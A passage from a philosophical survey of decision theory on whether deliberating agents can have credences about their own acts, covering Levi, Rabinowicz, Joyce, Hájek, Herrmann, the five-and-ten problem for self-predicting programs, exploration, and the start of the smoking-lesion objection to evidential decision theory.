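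As noted for Fishburn's model, a ban on act credences must also cover credences about everything that depends on the acts. In the exam example, an overall credence of 0.6 in passing would imply that P(study) is 0.5. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. He then cannot have a credence that his wife will worry. If he expects to make the same choice of dinner next Tuesday as tonight, he cannot have a credence about next Tuesday's dinner while he is choosing tonight's. If he has a twin who always chooses as he does, he cannot have a credence about what the twin will do. He cannot even have a credence of 0.9 that he will go on holiday somewhere, because it would mean that his credence in going to Italy is at most 0.9. The ban therefore rules out credences about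 much of the future, and about anything else that the agent's choice would be a sign of.

### Levi's betting argument

Levi treats the bet and the act as a single decision. If the same agent can pay 9 for a bet on the better act, B, that pays 10 if won, the agent has four options.

| | Do B | Do A |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 8 + 10 − 9 = 9 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Refuse the bet | 8 | 5 |

Taking the bet and doing B is best at any price below 10. At 10 the agent breaks even on the bet, so the highest acceptable price equals the prize. If credences are the same as betting rates, the agent must be certain of doing B. By the weak thesis, it then has no choice left to make. Levi concludes that an agent with a real choice should not have credences about what it will choose.

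Together, the two arguments give betting rates that cannot be the agent's probabilities for its acts. With a prize of 100, the agent will pay up to 100 for a bet on B, by Levi's calculation, and up to 97 for a bet on A, by Spohn's reasoning. The betting rates are therefore 1 and 0.97, which add up to 1.97. But the agent can do only one of the two acts, so its probabilities for them cannot add up to more than 1.

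### Whether a bet changes what it measures

Rabinowicz replies to Spohn that buying a bet on A is not the same as deciding to do A. If the agent is only 90% confident of doing A after buying the bet, paying 1 to win 5 is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, more than the 8 the agent could get from B alone. But paying 96 to win 100 is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (8 − 96) = −0.7. So the odds matter again as soon as the agent has a little doubt. The original argument works only if the agent is certain it will choose the best act, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty for anyone who can work out which act is best.

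Rabinowicz repairs the argument by dropping the certainty. An agent who thought A unlikely will think it more likely once someone offers a good prize for doing it. The offer changes the credence, so the agent's response can't measure the earlier credence. But the same is true of future acts. If someone offers the student a bet today that she will go running next month, the prize gives her a reason to run. The repaired argument would then rule out credences about her future acts, which Levi and most other defenders of the thesis want to allow.

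Bets can also interfere with things that are not choices. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because the prospect of the prize would keep him awake. This doesn't show that he has no credence about falling asleep. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, make the general point that a person's credence in a proposition can differ from their credence that it would be true if someone offered a bet on it.

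A defender of the strong thesis might try to distinguish present acts from future ones by imagining that the agent forgets each bet right after taking it. A forgotten bet on next month's run gives the student no reason to run, so it can measure her credence. With a present act, she chooses the bet and the act together and has no time to forget. Rabinowicz accepts that deliberating agents would have no act credences if credences simply were betting rates, but he infers that credences are not betting rates.

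Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal an act credence. The agent agrees either to buy or to sell a bet on the act at a stated price, with no idea which the other party will demand. Since the agent might end up on either side, the agreement gives it no extra reason to perform or avoid the act. Suppose its credence in the act is 0.6 and the bet pays 10 if the act is performed. At a price of 6, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At a price of 7, buying is worth −1 and selling is worth 1. A cautious agent, who looks at the lower of the two values, will accept the agreement only at a price of 6, which reveals its credence of 0.6. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is very rare, and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty would not give this result. The example shows that the idea of measuring an act credence makes sense, but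 it does not provide a practical method.

Rabinowicz objects to Levi's argument that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do each alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, the agent may be willing to pay 10 for the bet together with doing B, but not for the bet considered separately. Rabinowicz thinks that only the price for the bet considered separately would measure a credence.

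Levi answers that there is no such separate price. While the agent is choosing between A and B, the offer of a bet turns two options into four, and by hypothesis the agent can carry out any of them. If it lacks that control, it is not deciding between A and B, and it may predict what it will do as freely as anyone else. Levi holds that a betting rate always depends on the situation in which the bet is offered, and he denies that the agent has a rate for A "period".

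This is a good defence of the way he sets up the choice, but it doesn't show that credences must match betting rates. Levi says that his own argument always assumed they must, and that without this assumption act credences would be coherent but "a useless epiphenomenon". So the two philosophers agree that ordinary bets cannot reveal act credences, and their dispute is about whether such credences have any use.

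### What act credences could be used for

Rabinowicz questions why an agent would discard credences that do no harm. Suppose that last week the student was 50% confident of studying, because she had studied for about half of her previous exams. When she sits down to decide, she still remembers those exams, and starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against her estimate. He suggests that such credences may even help her, because she can spend less time thinking about an act that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose.

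Act credences can also change during deliberation, and these changes can affect which act the agent prefers. In a well-known example, a man wants to avoid Death, who is good at predicting which of two towns he will go to. As the man starts to favour one town, he becomes more confident that he will go there, and so more confident that Death is waiting there. That gives him a reason to prefer the other town, but the same thing happens when he starts to favour that one. Rabinowicz thinks that act credences help explain this instability. Skyrms developed a general account in which a deliberating agent revises their act credences step by step, and the expected utilities of the acts change in response.

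Spohn told Rabinowicz privately that these uses treat decision theory as a theory of how deliberation unfolds, and he thinks it is entirely inadequate for that. His own argument concerned the comparison an agent makes at the moment of choice. He seems to be right about that comparison, since the credence in an act cancels in Jeffrey's formula and does not appear in Savage's. But this shows only that the comparison does not need act credences. Hájek argues that the main purpose of credences is to record uncertainty, whether or not a particular decision uses them. If one of two universities offering someone a job raises its salary by $10,000, it seems natural for that person to think they are now more likely to go there, even though they have not finished deciding.

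Replying to Levi in 2002, Joyce agreed that act credences cannot justify an act, and that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he thought that they help to explain how an act comes about. On his account, as set out in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019), the student's confidence in "I decide to study" rises as studying comes to look better than skipping. When she is certain that she decides to study, she has decided. Given Joyce's condition Efficacy, she is then equally confident that she will study.

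This would be wishful thinking if she were forming beliefs about the weather, but Joyce argues that her beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. If being confident that she will decide to study makes her decide to study, her confidence supplies its own evidence. She can therefore set aside her earlier evidence, such as her record of studying for half of her exams. Joyce limits this freedom to the acts the agent is deliberating about now.

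### How agents know their own minds

Defenders of the strong thesis still have to explain why the student's friends could estimate the chance that she will study but she could not. This seems strange, because she knows at least as much about her habits as they do and can also notice her own inclinations. Hájek gives the example of someone who knows a great deal about an unidentified person's situation, forms credences about what that person will choose, and then learns that they are that person. Defenders would have to explain why learning this should make all of those credences disappear.

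*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) begins its answer with the example of a detective, Miss Marple. Until lunch, she was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident, but she has not reached a new figure either. People take time to revise their beliefs, and they may have no credence to report while they do so. On this view, an agent who is deliberating lacks credences about her own acts for the same ordinary reason.

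That makes the gaps seem less alarming, but it does not show that they have to occur. Marple could use 75% as a provisional figure, and the student could use 50%. Liu and Price therefore turn to the philosopher Richard Moran for a deeper reason. If you ask people whether they believe it is raining, they normally think about the weather, not about their own minds. Moran calls this transparency. From the inside, "Do I believe this?" turns into "Is this true?" Similarly, "What am I going to do?" normally turns into "What should I do?" People can learn about their own minds by gathering evidence, as an observer would, or by making up their minds. Liu and Price conclude that while people are making up their minds, the second way of knowing replaces the first.

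They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether the guest will have toast today and whether the guest expects to have it tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If the owner instead asks, "Will you have toast today, and do you expect to?", the second half seems to add nothing, because the guest can only answer it by deciding whether to have toast.

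Liu and Price also argue that much of the dispute is about words. A guest could carry a phone that predicts their orders from past behaviour. If the guest and the phone together count as an agent, that agent has act credences while it deliberates. A modeller could also keep the guest's credence from the previous evening and still call it a credence. In neither case would the number function in the guest's own thinking as a credence usually does.

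Liu and Price interpret the disagreement between Joyce and Levi in the same way. Frank Ramsey held that whether to perform an act is not "an intellectual problem" for the person deciding, because that person makes the answer true rather than discovering it. On his view, a belief about the act comes only after the intention to perform it. Joyce instead regards the intention as partly made up of a belief. Liu and Price point out that both views treat the result of deliberation as free from the agent's prior evidence. Levi could hardly deny that people form intentions, and Joyce does not think that a deliberating agent has to predict its choice from past behaviour.

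This reading removes much of the disagreement, but one substantive claim remains. According to Liu and Price, people cannot treat what they will do as a question for evidence while they are deciding it. Joyce says only that they may set the evidence aside. Both claims would be in doubt if people could rationally predict a decision from evidence and then make it with the prediction still in mind.

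### Predicted weakness and predicted success

In her reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova states the thesis in a way that suits this test, as the view that a deliberating person cannot rationally take into account evidence about what they are likely to do. This is different from having no credences about one's own acts. Someone could have such a credence and ignore it, as Joyce recommends, or refuse to give a number but still be influenced by their past behaviour.

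The usual example is Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a book review but predicts that he will not get round to it. Suppose that accepting the invitation and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that he will write it, accepting is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6,

so he should decline. This does not refute the strong thesis. He is now choosing whether to accept, and writing is a later act about which Levi allows him a credence. But if the thesis forbade him to consider any evidence about what he is likely to do, it would tell him to ignore the best reason he has for declining.

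Berislav Marušić has argued for a middle course. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) reads him as saying that people should treat evidence of their own weakness as evidence that the task is difficult, and plan accordingly, rather than use it to predict what they will do. Hieronymi agrees about the planning but thinks that the same evidence can also support a prediction. Procrastinate's trouble, for example, may be that he cannot rely on himself to start the review, rather than that it is hard to write.

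White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a complete ban on predicting one's own acts, but proposes a limit on how people may use the prediction. In one example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will probably reveal a friend's secret eventually. In the first version, he decides to reveal it now because it will make him popular with the people he is with. In the second, he reveals it now because he would otherwise do so later, when it would cause more harm. Both Pierres make the same prediction, but only the first uses his weakness as an opportunity to get something he should have given up.

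Jeffrey's formula does not by itself capture White's constraint. If Pierre values popularity and is certain he will reveal the secret sooner or later, the formula may favour revealing it now for either reason. The constraint would have to be built into the values Pierre gives to the results, or added as a separate rule about which reasons count. Either way, it restricts how Pierre uses his credence that he will reveal the secret, but does not forbid him to have it.

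All these cases involve a later act, so a defender of the strong thesis can accept them. Hieronymi's draft from April 2026 tests the thesis more directly with people who predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. In one example, someone is considering whether to adopt a child. A close friend is confident that they will, and they trust the friend's judgement. "Yes, I know I will", they say. But it is a large decision, and they do not yet see their reasons in the way the friend expects them to. They confidently predict that they will adopt, based on the friend's testimony, but they have not yet decided to.

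Hieronymi argues that this person does not have to forget or suspend the prediction in order to decide. As they come to see the reasons for adopting, they may become more confident that the friend knows them well. The future has to be open to them only in the sense that it depends on what they decide. It does not have to be uncertain, because they may be certain what they will decide. Someone with a genetic condition, by contrast, may be uncertain whether it will develop but has nothing to decide if none of their choices would affect it.

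Liu and Price could compare the friend's testimony to the phone's prediction of its owner's breakfast order. But the person in Hieronymi's example believes the prediction, and might already clear out a spare room because of it. The belief is based on evidence and guides action, so it has two of the main features of a credence. A defender could still say that the person is not deliberating while they clear out the room, and that they stop having the belief whenever they return to the question of whether to adopt. That is hard to test, and it makes the thesis less interesting, since someone who takes weeks to decide would then have credences about their own act for most of that time.

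The example therefore counts against the claim that evidence about a decision has no role in the thinking of the person making it. But predicting a decision does not replace making it. As Hieronymi stresses, evidence that a person will adopt a child, however strong, is not itself a reason to adopt one.

### What remains undecided for Jeffrey's framework

Suppose everyone agreed to use "act credence" for the strength of an intention, an estimate from past behaviour, and a prediction by someone else. These could differ, since the student might lean strongly towards studying, have studied half the time in the past, and have a friend who expects her to skip. Jeffrey's framework has one probability function, so it can assign only one value to P(study).

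| Source of the number | P(study) | P(pass) | Desirability of "study or skip" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present leaning | 0.8 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Her past behaviour | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Her friend's prediction | 0.2 | 0.42 | −1.2 |

Studying still scores 2 and skipping −2 in every row, so she can choose without deciding which number is right. But she needs to know which row to use if someone offers her a bet on passing, or if she wonders how well the week is likely to go.

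The choice matters even more when revising is only a sign that she learned the material last year. Suppose her credence that she learned it is 0.9 if she revises and 0.3 if she skips. If P(revise) measures the strength of her intention, then as it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, her credence that she learned the material rises from 0.6 to 0.78. Joyce's point about self-fulfilling beliefs can justify her growing confidence that she will revise, but not her growing confidence about last year, because nothing she believes now will make it true that she learned the material then. She can avoid this result only if her conditional credences change as she deliberates, and then the act credence may no longer cancel out of the comparison.

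A supporter of Jeffrey could instead accept the strong thesis and leave gaps in the probability function. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent might have P(pass | study) without having P(study), as long as the gaps could be filled consistently. Jeffrey came to accept that people do not have probabilities for every proposition. The gaps would not change the desirability of any act. But the agent would no longer rank "study or skip", so Bolker's theorem, which derives probabilities from a complete ranking of propositions, would need much weaker assumptions.

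The gaps would also have to include some conditional credences. Suppose the student's credence that she studies is 0.75 given that she passes and 0.125 given that she fails. Together with her credences of 0.9 in passing if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't, these imply that P(study) is 0.5. She could therefore keep her credences in results given acts, but not all of her credences in acts given results.

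Levi thinks that this gives up what was distinctive about Jeffrey's theory. In his view, Savage's acts, states and consequences can all be propositions too, and the real difference is that Savage limits which of them have unconditional probabilities. If acts lose theirs, Jeffrey's theory comes close to Fishburn's. This conclusion is also awkward for supporters of the causal rule, because their rule may need the same forbidden credences. When revising is a sign of whether she learned the material, the student applies the rule using her unconditional credence that she learned it. That credence and her conditional credences together determine P(revise). She doesn't need the unconditional credence in this case, because skipping is better by 2 whether or not she learned the material, but she would need it if neither act were better in every state.

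Agreement about words also does not settle whether Jeffrey's framework suits an agent that models itself. Herrmann wanted such an agent to have the same kinds of attitude towards its own acts as towards everything else. If act credences are self-fulfilling and free from prior evidence, as Joyce thinks, they do not respond to evidence as the agent's other credences do. Hieronymi's cases are more encouraging for Herrmann, because the person considering adoption predicts their own decision from the same sort of evidence they would use to predict anyone else's.

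## Acts the agent is certain it will not perform

Even if a deliberating agent can have credences about its own acts, Jeffrey's theory requires those credences to stay above zero. If the student becomes certain that she will study, her credence in skipping is zero, so the desirability of skipping is undefined and the theory can no longer rank studying above it.

### Dividing by zero

Let *p* be the student's credence that she will skip. Her credence in passing if she skips is 0.3, so "skip and pass" has credence 0.3*p* and "skip and fail" has credence 0.7*p*. Jeffrey's formula gives

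U(skip) = (5 × 0.3*p* − 5 × 0.7*p*) / *p* = −2*p* / *p*.

This is −2 for every positive *p*, however small, but it is 0/0 when *p* is zero. She cannot recover the −2 from her other credences, because "skip and pass" and "skip and fail" now both have credence 0, as they would if she thought that skipping guaranteed a pass. Her probability function no longer contains her opinion about what would happen if she skipped.

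Savage's and Fishburn's formulas avoid the problem because neither contains a credence in the act. In Jeffrey's theory, the student may become certain that she will study because studying is better than skipping, but once she is certain, she can no longer compare the two.

### How self-knowledge leads to certainty

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey describes a dinner guest who is choosing between red and white wine and prefers to bring red. In a passage Herrmann quotes, Jeffrey says that if the choice were totally in the guest's power, the probability of bringing red should be 1, "since the preferred act will be performed". Jeffrey also suggested that people can often only try to do something. The philosopher Joseph Sneed developed this suggestion in 1966 and concluded that the agent's credence in the chosen act should end up near 1 instead of at 1. This explains why the guest should be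 less than certain of bringing red, since the bottle might break on the way. But if the guest can try at will, and trying to bring red is clearly better, the guest should be certain of trying.

Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, made the same point about acts in general. Someone who can make A true at will, and is convinced that A is better than every other option, knows that they will make A true, so P(A) = 1. Jeffrey's answer this time was that preferences may change before the person acts. Until then they can reasonably give A a credence below 1, but if they still prefer A when the time comes to act, they must be certain that they will make A true.

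Schick (1988), in *Self-knowledge, uncertainty, and choice*, a paper first published in 1979, spells out what an agent has to believe for this to happen. Applied to the student, the beliefs are that

1. her options will be to study or to skip;
2. she will rank studying higher;
3. she will choose the option she ranks highest;
4. she will do whatever she chooses to do; and
5. she will not change her mind about any of this before she chooses.

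These beliefs commit her to believing that she will study. If she does believe it when the time comes, she has nothing left to decide. The third belief could be about a different rule. If she believed that she always takes the first option on a list, she could predict her choice just as well.

Schick begins with the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who held that people could not choose what they do if history were a book already written. Schick's own argument does not assume a fixed future. It applies even if the student's beliefs about herself are false, so he calls the problem one of "forebelief". He concludes that people cannot know the whole truth about themselves during a period in which they will make an effective choice.

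The argument shows what the student is committed to believing, but she may not have worked it out yet. Hájek points out that someone who is certain of choosing rationally may still have to deliberate to discover which act is rational. An ideally rational agent would see the answer immediately, so it would have no need to deliberate, whether or not it had act credences. Hájek suggests that the slogan for such an agent should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". This reply works well for real people but is less useful to Jeffrey, because the agent in his theory is usually ideal, with credences that already reflect everything that follows logically from what it knows.

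### Levi's objection that no choice remains

A principle of rational choice is supposed to separate the available acts it permits, which are called admissible, from those it does not. According to Levi's betting argument, an agent with act credences must be certain that it will choose an admissible act. Under the weak thesis, an act that the agent is certain not to perform is not one of its options, so only admissible acts are available. If the student has act credences, studying is therefore her only option, and the advice to choose the act with the highest desirability excludes none of her options.

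Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he gives up act credences to avoid it. He does not say that it is contradictory. A person could consistently accept that they never have more than one option, unless several are tied for best.

He also distinguishes probability zero from impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability 1. But a sequence in which it doesn't is still possible, and nobody has to rule it out. Levi requires the available acts to be serious possibilities, meaning that the agent's full beliefs do not rule them out. An act could meet this requirement and still have a credence of zero.

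Distinguishing zero probability from impossibility does not fix Jeffrey's formula, which divides by zero whenever an act has probability zero, even if the act is possible. The distinction does not weaken Levi's argument either, since he thinks the agent must be absolutely certain of choosing an admissible act. In the version of Jeffrey's theory covered by Bolker's theorem, the distinction disappears because every possible proposition has a positive probability.

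Hájek has two further replies. First, options can tie. If red and white wine are equally good, both are admissible and the diner must still choose. If they toss a coin, they should give each wine a credence of ½. Second, rational agents need not be certain that they are rational, since their evidence about this is rarely conclusive. Herrmann answers that it would be a "sorry conclusion" if people could choose only when it didn't matter which option they took, or only when they doubted their own rationality. Besides, Schick's argument works for any agent that knows its own rule of choice, rational or not.

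A little self-doubt would keep the student's credence in skipping above zero, but it could also distort the desirability of skipping. Suppose she thinks she would skip only if she had a breakdown. The desirability of skipping is then the value of skipping during a breakdown, which is not what she wants to compare with studying.

### Whether an act can be certain not to happen and still be open

Joyce rejects the inference from "I am certain I won't do this" to "this is not available to me". In his 2002 reply to Levi, which Herrmann sets out in detail, Joyce distinguishes two kinds of possibility. Something is a serious *epistemic* possibility if the agent could give it a positive credence without contradicting anything it is certain of. Something is a serious *practical* possibility if, when deciding, the agent is rationally required to take into account that it might be true.

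Suppose the student is certain that she won't be at the blues festival. If she is certain because the organisers have cancelled it, going is no longer an option. But if she is certain because she has decided to study, Joyce thinks that going is still practically possible. Her certainty rests on her own decision, which she can reverse. If she did, she would lose her evidence that she will stay at home and gain conclusive evidence that she will go. Joyce holds that this is enough to keep the act open, even if the student is sure that she will not change her mind. Hájek says much the same of a diner who is certain to choose the red wine but is still able to choose the white.

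Herrmann replies that if the student thinks there is any chance she will change her mind, her credence in going is not zero, and the problem does not arise. If she thinks there is no chance, her ability to change her mind does not affect anything she expects to happen. Joyce has given her a power that her own model of the world does not contain, which violates Herrmann's austerity condition. Herrmann considers this "dangerously close to libertarian free will", the view that people could have acted otherwise even if all the causes of their action had been the same. He adds that an event with probability zero contributes nothing to an expected utility, so it is hard to see why a rational agent would have to consider it.

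This objection seems to exclude too much. An engineer who is certain that nobody will open a valve can still believe that opening it would flood the plant, and this belief about valves and water is why the valve stays shut. Similarly, the student's belief that she would probably fail if she skipped is about exams and revision, not about any special power of hers. Joyce may be wrong about what makes an act available, but an agent can have opinions about what would follow from something it is sure will not happen.

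Herrmann explains such opinions as a way of learning for the future. Someone who must pick one of two rooms, knowing only that one contains $100 and the other nothing, might choose the empty room and say, "I would have been richer in the other one." Given what they knew, they did nothing wrong. Herrmann thinks the remark is useful only because it may help them with the next pair of rooms. This is plausible for regrets, but it fits the valve less well, because the engineer relies on the belief now. Herrmann could say that the engineer should not be completely certain that the valve will stay shut. That is probably right for most real cases, but he would then need to explain what makes the remaining doubt the right kind for comparing acts.

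### Uncertainty that lasts as long as deliberation

Herrmann's own solution develops Jeffrey's 1977 suggestion. While the student still has things to learn that bear on her choice, she has positive credence in both acts and can compare them. Once she has learned them all, her credence in studying reaches 1. The desirability of skipping is then undefined, but she no longer needs to compare the acts.

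On this account, Levi is right about the final moment, which he calls the "Moment of Truth". The agent never reaches a point at which it has taken in all its information and still has several acts open, some of which a principle of choice then eliminates. Levi contrasts rational agents, which apply such principles to their own options, with rational automata, which only behave as the principles require. He thinks automata, unlike agents, can predict their own choices. Herrmann accepts that people may be able to see themselves only as automata in this sense, and suggests that we may have to accept this if we regard ourselves as part of nature.

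Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, calls an agent's uncertainty *epistemic* if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and *agentive* if it arises because the agent has not fully used its power to decide. Herrmann's proposal in effect treats all of a deliberating agent's uncertainty as epistemic. This works well for Hyperion, who is waiting to hear from Phoebe, but much less well for an agent with nothing left to learn.

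Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it is an ideal reasoner and knows all this, it should be certain from the start that it will take the $10. It never compares the two acts, because taking the $5 never has a desirability, but it still takes the larger bill.

Suppose an otherwise similar agent is certain it will take the $5. Taking the $5 has a desirability of 5 and the desirability of taking the $10 is undefined, so taking the $5 has the highest defined desirability. The agent takes the $5, as it predicted. Its credences and desirabilities are consistent, and it follows the evidential rule as far as the rule applies. Herrmann's desirability tracking does not identify the mistake either. By that test, neither agent sees itself as having a decision to make, so the test does not distinguish between them.

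### The five-and-ten problem

Researchers who study embedded agents have found that a reasonable-looking program can become certain, through valid reasoning, that it will take the smaller bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this case, known as the five-and-ten problem.

The agent is a computer program that knows its own source code and that of its small universe, in which it receives whichever bill it takes. Before acting, it spends a long time searching for proofs about what each act leads to. It takes the $5 if it proves that taking the $5 leads to an amount x, that taking the $10 leads to an amount y, and that x is larger than y. Otherwise, it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

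Let S be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. The argument relies on this result.

1. Suppose that S is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find the proof. According to S, the $5 is the better choice, so the agent takes it.
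2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. The second half of S is a material conditional with a false "if" part, so it is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. The conditional "If it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, though it sounds false, because the agent does not take the $10. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved this conditional. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Thinking longer does not correct the error, since the argument works only if the agent thinks for long enough.

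Jeffrey's formula gives the unchosen act no value, while in this logical version the agent can prove any claim about the unchosen act's value. Either way, the agent has no fact about the $10 that it could use to correct its choice.

The program may look rigged because it takes the $10 only by default, so Demski and Garrabrant consider another agent that looks for any proof about the results of both acts and takes whichever act has the better result according to the proof. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But in a universe that is harder to reason about, the legitimate proof can be much longer without the spurious one being much longer, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

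People who know that they will take the $10 can also have absurd beliefs about the alternative, and might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." That belief is harmless because it is about the worse act, whereas the formal agent has an equally absurd belief about the better one. Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that nobody yet understands how an agent should work out the consequences of its acts, even when it knows everything else about the world. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will have this trouble with banknotes.

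### Making conditional credences basic

One repair is to treat P(pass | skip) as a basic attitude instead of defining it as a ratio. The student can then have a credence of 0 in skipping and a credence of 0.3 in passing if she skips. The desirability of skipping is again −2. Liu and Price trace this approach to Ramsey, who thought it evident that people could have a degree of belief in one thing given another without any definite degree of belief in the second. Hájek has long defended it on other grounds. He argues that the probability of G given G should be 1 even if the proposition G has no probability, and the ratio formula cannot give that result.

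The repair lets the student keep the right conditional credence, but it doesn't determine which one is right. When P(skip) was positive, her credences in "skip and pass" and "skip and fail" fixed her credences conditional on skipping. When P(skip) is zero, both of those credences are zero, and any conditional credence in passing is consistent with them. The agent that is certain of taking the $5 could have a credence of 1 in getting nothing if it takes the $10, and experience would never correct it because it never takes the $10. Its ranking of propositions doesn't determine the right credence either, if the ranking covers only propositions with positive credences. The obvious source is the agent's beliefs about what its acts would bring about. Using those beliefs would take Jeffrey's theory closer to Joyce's, and Herrmann would object to the extra structure for the same reason as before.

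The repair also has a limit when the agent is a program. A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent knows its own code and all of mathematics, "I take the $10" may therefore be a contradiction, not just something that won't happen. The usual theories that treat conditional probability as basic either leave probabilities given a contradiction undefined or set them all to 1. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an account of such agents has to cover logically impossible suppositions, which most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not.

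### Small random deviations

Another way to avoid acts with probability zero is to ensure that the agent might perform any act. The possibility of hardware failure is not enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10 to a working agent, but a damaged agent always goes right and ends up with −100. Since only damaged agents go right, the desirability of going right is −100. A working agent therefore goes left, so it remains true that only damaged agents go right.

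A better method is to have the agent deviate on purpose. In *epsilon-exploration*, it takes each act with some small probability and learns from the results. Suppose the agent on the path is damaged once in 10,000 trips and explores the right path once in 1,000. Going right is then worth

(0.001 × 10 − 0.0001 × 100) / 0.0011 = 0,

which is a great improvement on −100 but still less than 5. To discover that the right path is better, the agent would have to explore it more than 21 times as often as it suffers damage.

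Exploration loses value when the other act is worse. A student who skipped revision before one exam in every hundred to keep her estimates accurate would lose 4 units of value each time she skipped. The method also needs many similar decisions to learn from, so it offers little help with a choice that someone faces once.

The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a special case and fail to apply what it learns from exploring to its ordinary decisions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

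Even then, the results may mislead, because an act can have different consequences when it is a rare accident than when it is a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies to be a security guard in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who would not steal. A settled policy of stealing would lead the interviewer to reject the applicant, but a random theft might have no consequences, since the interviewer cannot foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single lapse. An agent that learned about stealing only from its random thefts would therefore overestimate the value of stealing.

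### Keeping the agent from predicting itself

The remaining repair is to keep the agent from knowing what it will do until it has done it. Levi and Spohn do this by excluding credences about the agent's own acts. Skyrms's agents make up their minds step by step instead of calculating everything at once. Real agents have some protection anyway, because working out what to do takes time.

But it is not enough for the agent to be ignorant of its choice. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has not settled on the $5 when it begins its search, and takes it because it proves a conditional about the $10. Blocking that proof would require limiting what the agent can prove about the consequences of its acts, which it needs to know in order to choose.

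Other predictors can also end the agent's ignorance of what it will do, by telling it their predictions. An agent that always did the opposite of what it heard could never receive an accurate prediction. But if the agent would fulfil any of several predictions if it heard them, a predictor can control what the agent does by choosing which one to announce.

Demski has since given a further reason to think that zero credences are hard to avoid. A *decision procedure* takes an agent's credences, values and available acts, and returns an act. A *decision problem* is a set-up for testing how well different procedures do. The problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the credences it supplies match what happens when that procedure makes the choices. If a procedure never takes the $5 in a certain situation, the calibrated credence in taking it there is zero, and the evidential rule cannot evaluate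 the act, even though the zero comes from accurate self-knowledge rather than overconfidence. If a procedure explores an act 1% of the time, the calibrated credence in that act is 0.01, so exploration is compatible with calibration, but keeping a credence of one half in an act the agent never performs is not.

One could argue that requiring calibration is unfair. David Lewis wanted decision theory to be able to advise people who are slightly irrational, at least in what they know about themselves. Demski replies that someone designing an agent would not introduce such a flaw on purpose, but grants that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances and that learning does not always correct these mistakes.

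The agent that takes the $5 predicts its own behaviour perfectly, so calibration alone cannot show what is wrong with it. The mistake shows up when someone puts a different procedure into the same problem and that procedure gets $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that anyone who makes this comparison has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, which is most of the difficulty. The agent itself cannot observe how the result depends on what fills the hole.

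## The objection that an act is judged as news about the agent

The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory applies even when every act has a positive credence and every conditional credence is accurate. P(S | A) reflects both what act A would bring about and what it would reveal about the agent's past, body or character. The evidential rule does not separate the two, so it can favour an act that does no good just because people who perform it tend to be better off.

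### Desirability as news value

Briggs describes the desirability of a proposition as its news value, meaning how glad or sorry the agent would be to learn that it is true. The usual scale gives a value of 0 to a proposition that is already certain, because learning it would be neither good news nor bad. This reading explains the name "evidential", since an act has high news value if performing it would be evidence that things will go well. Briggs contrasts news value with use value, which depends on what the act causes.

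The objection is that only use value should guide choice. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, Stalnaker (1980) considers an act that makes a desirable state more probable without helping to bring it about. He thinks "only an ostrich" would count this as a reason to perform the act, because the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, reports the same complaint, that an agent following the evidential rule will sometimes manage the news by choosing an act because it is an encouraging sign, even though another act would leave things better.

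### The smoking lesion

The standard example goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. As Jeffrey recounts, Fisher argued in 1959 that scientists should take seriously the possibility that a gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers still use the hypothesis as a thought experiment. In one version, a lesion makes people likely to smoke and always causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless.

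Suppose an agent values smoking at 10 and having the lesion at −100. Its credence in having the lesion is 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it abstains.

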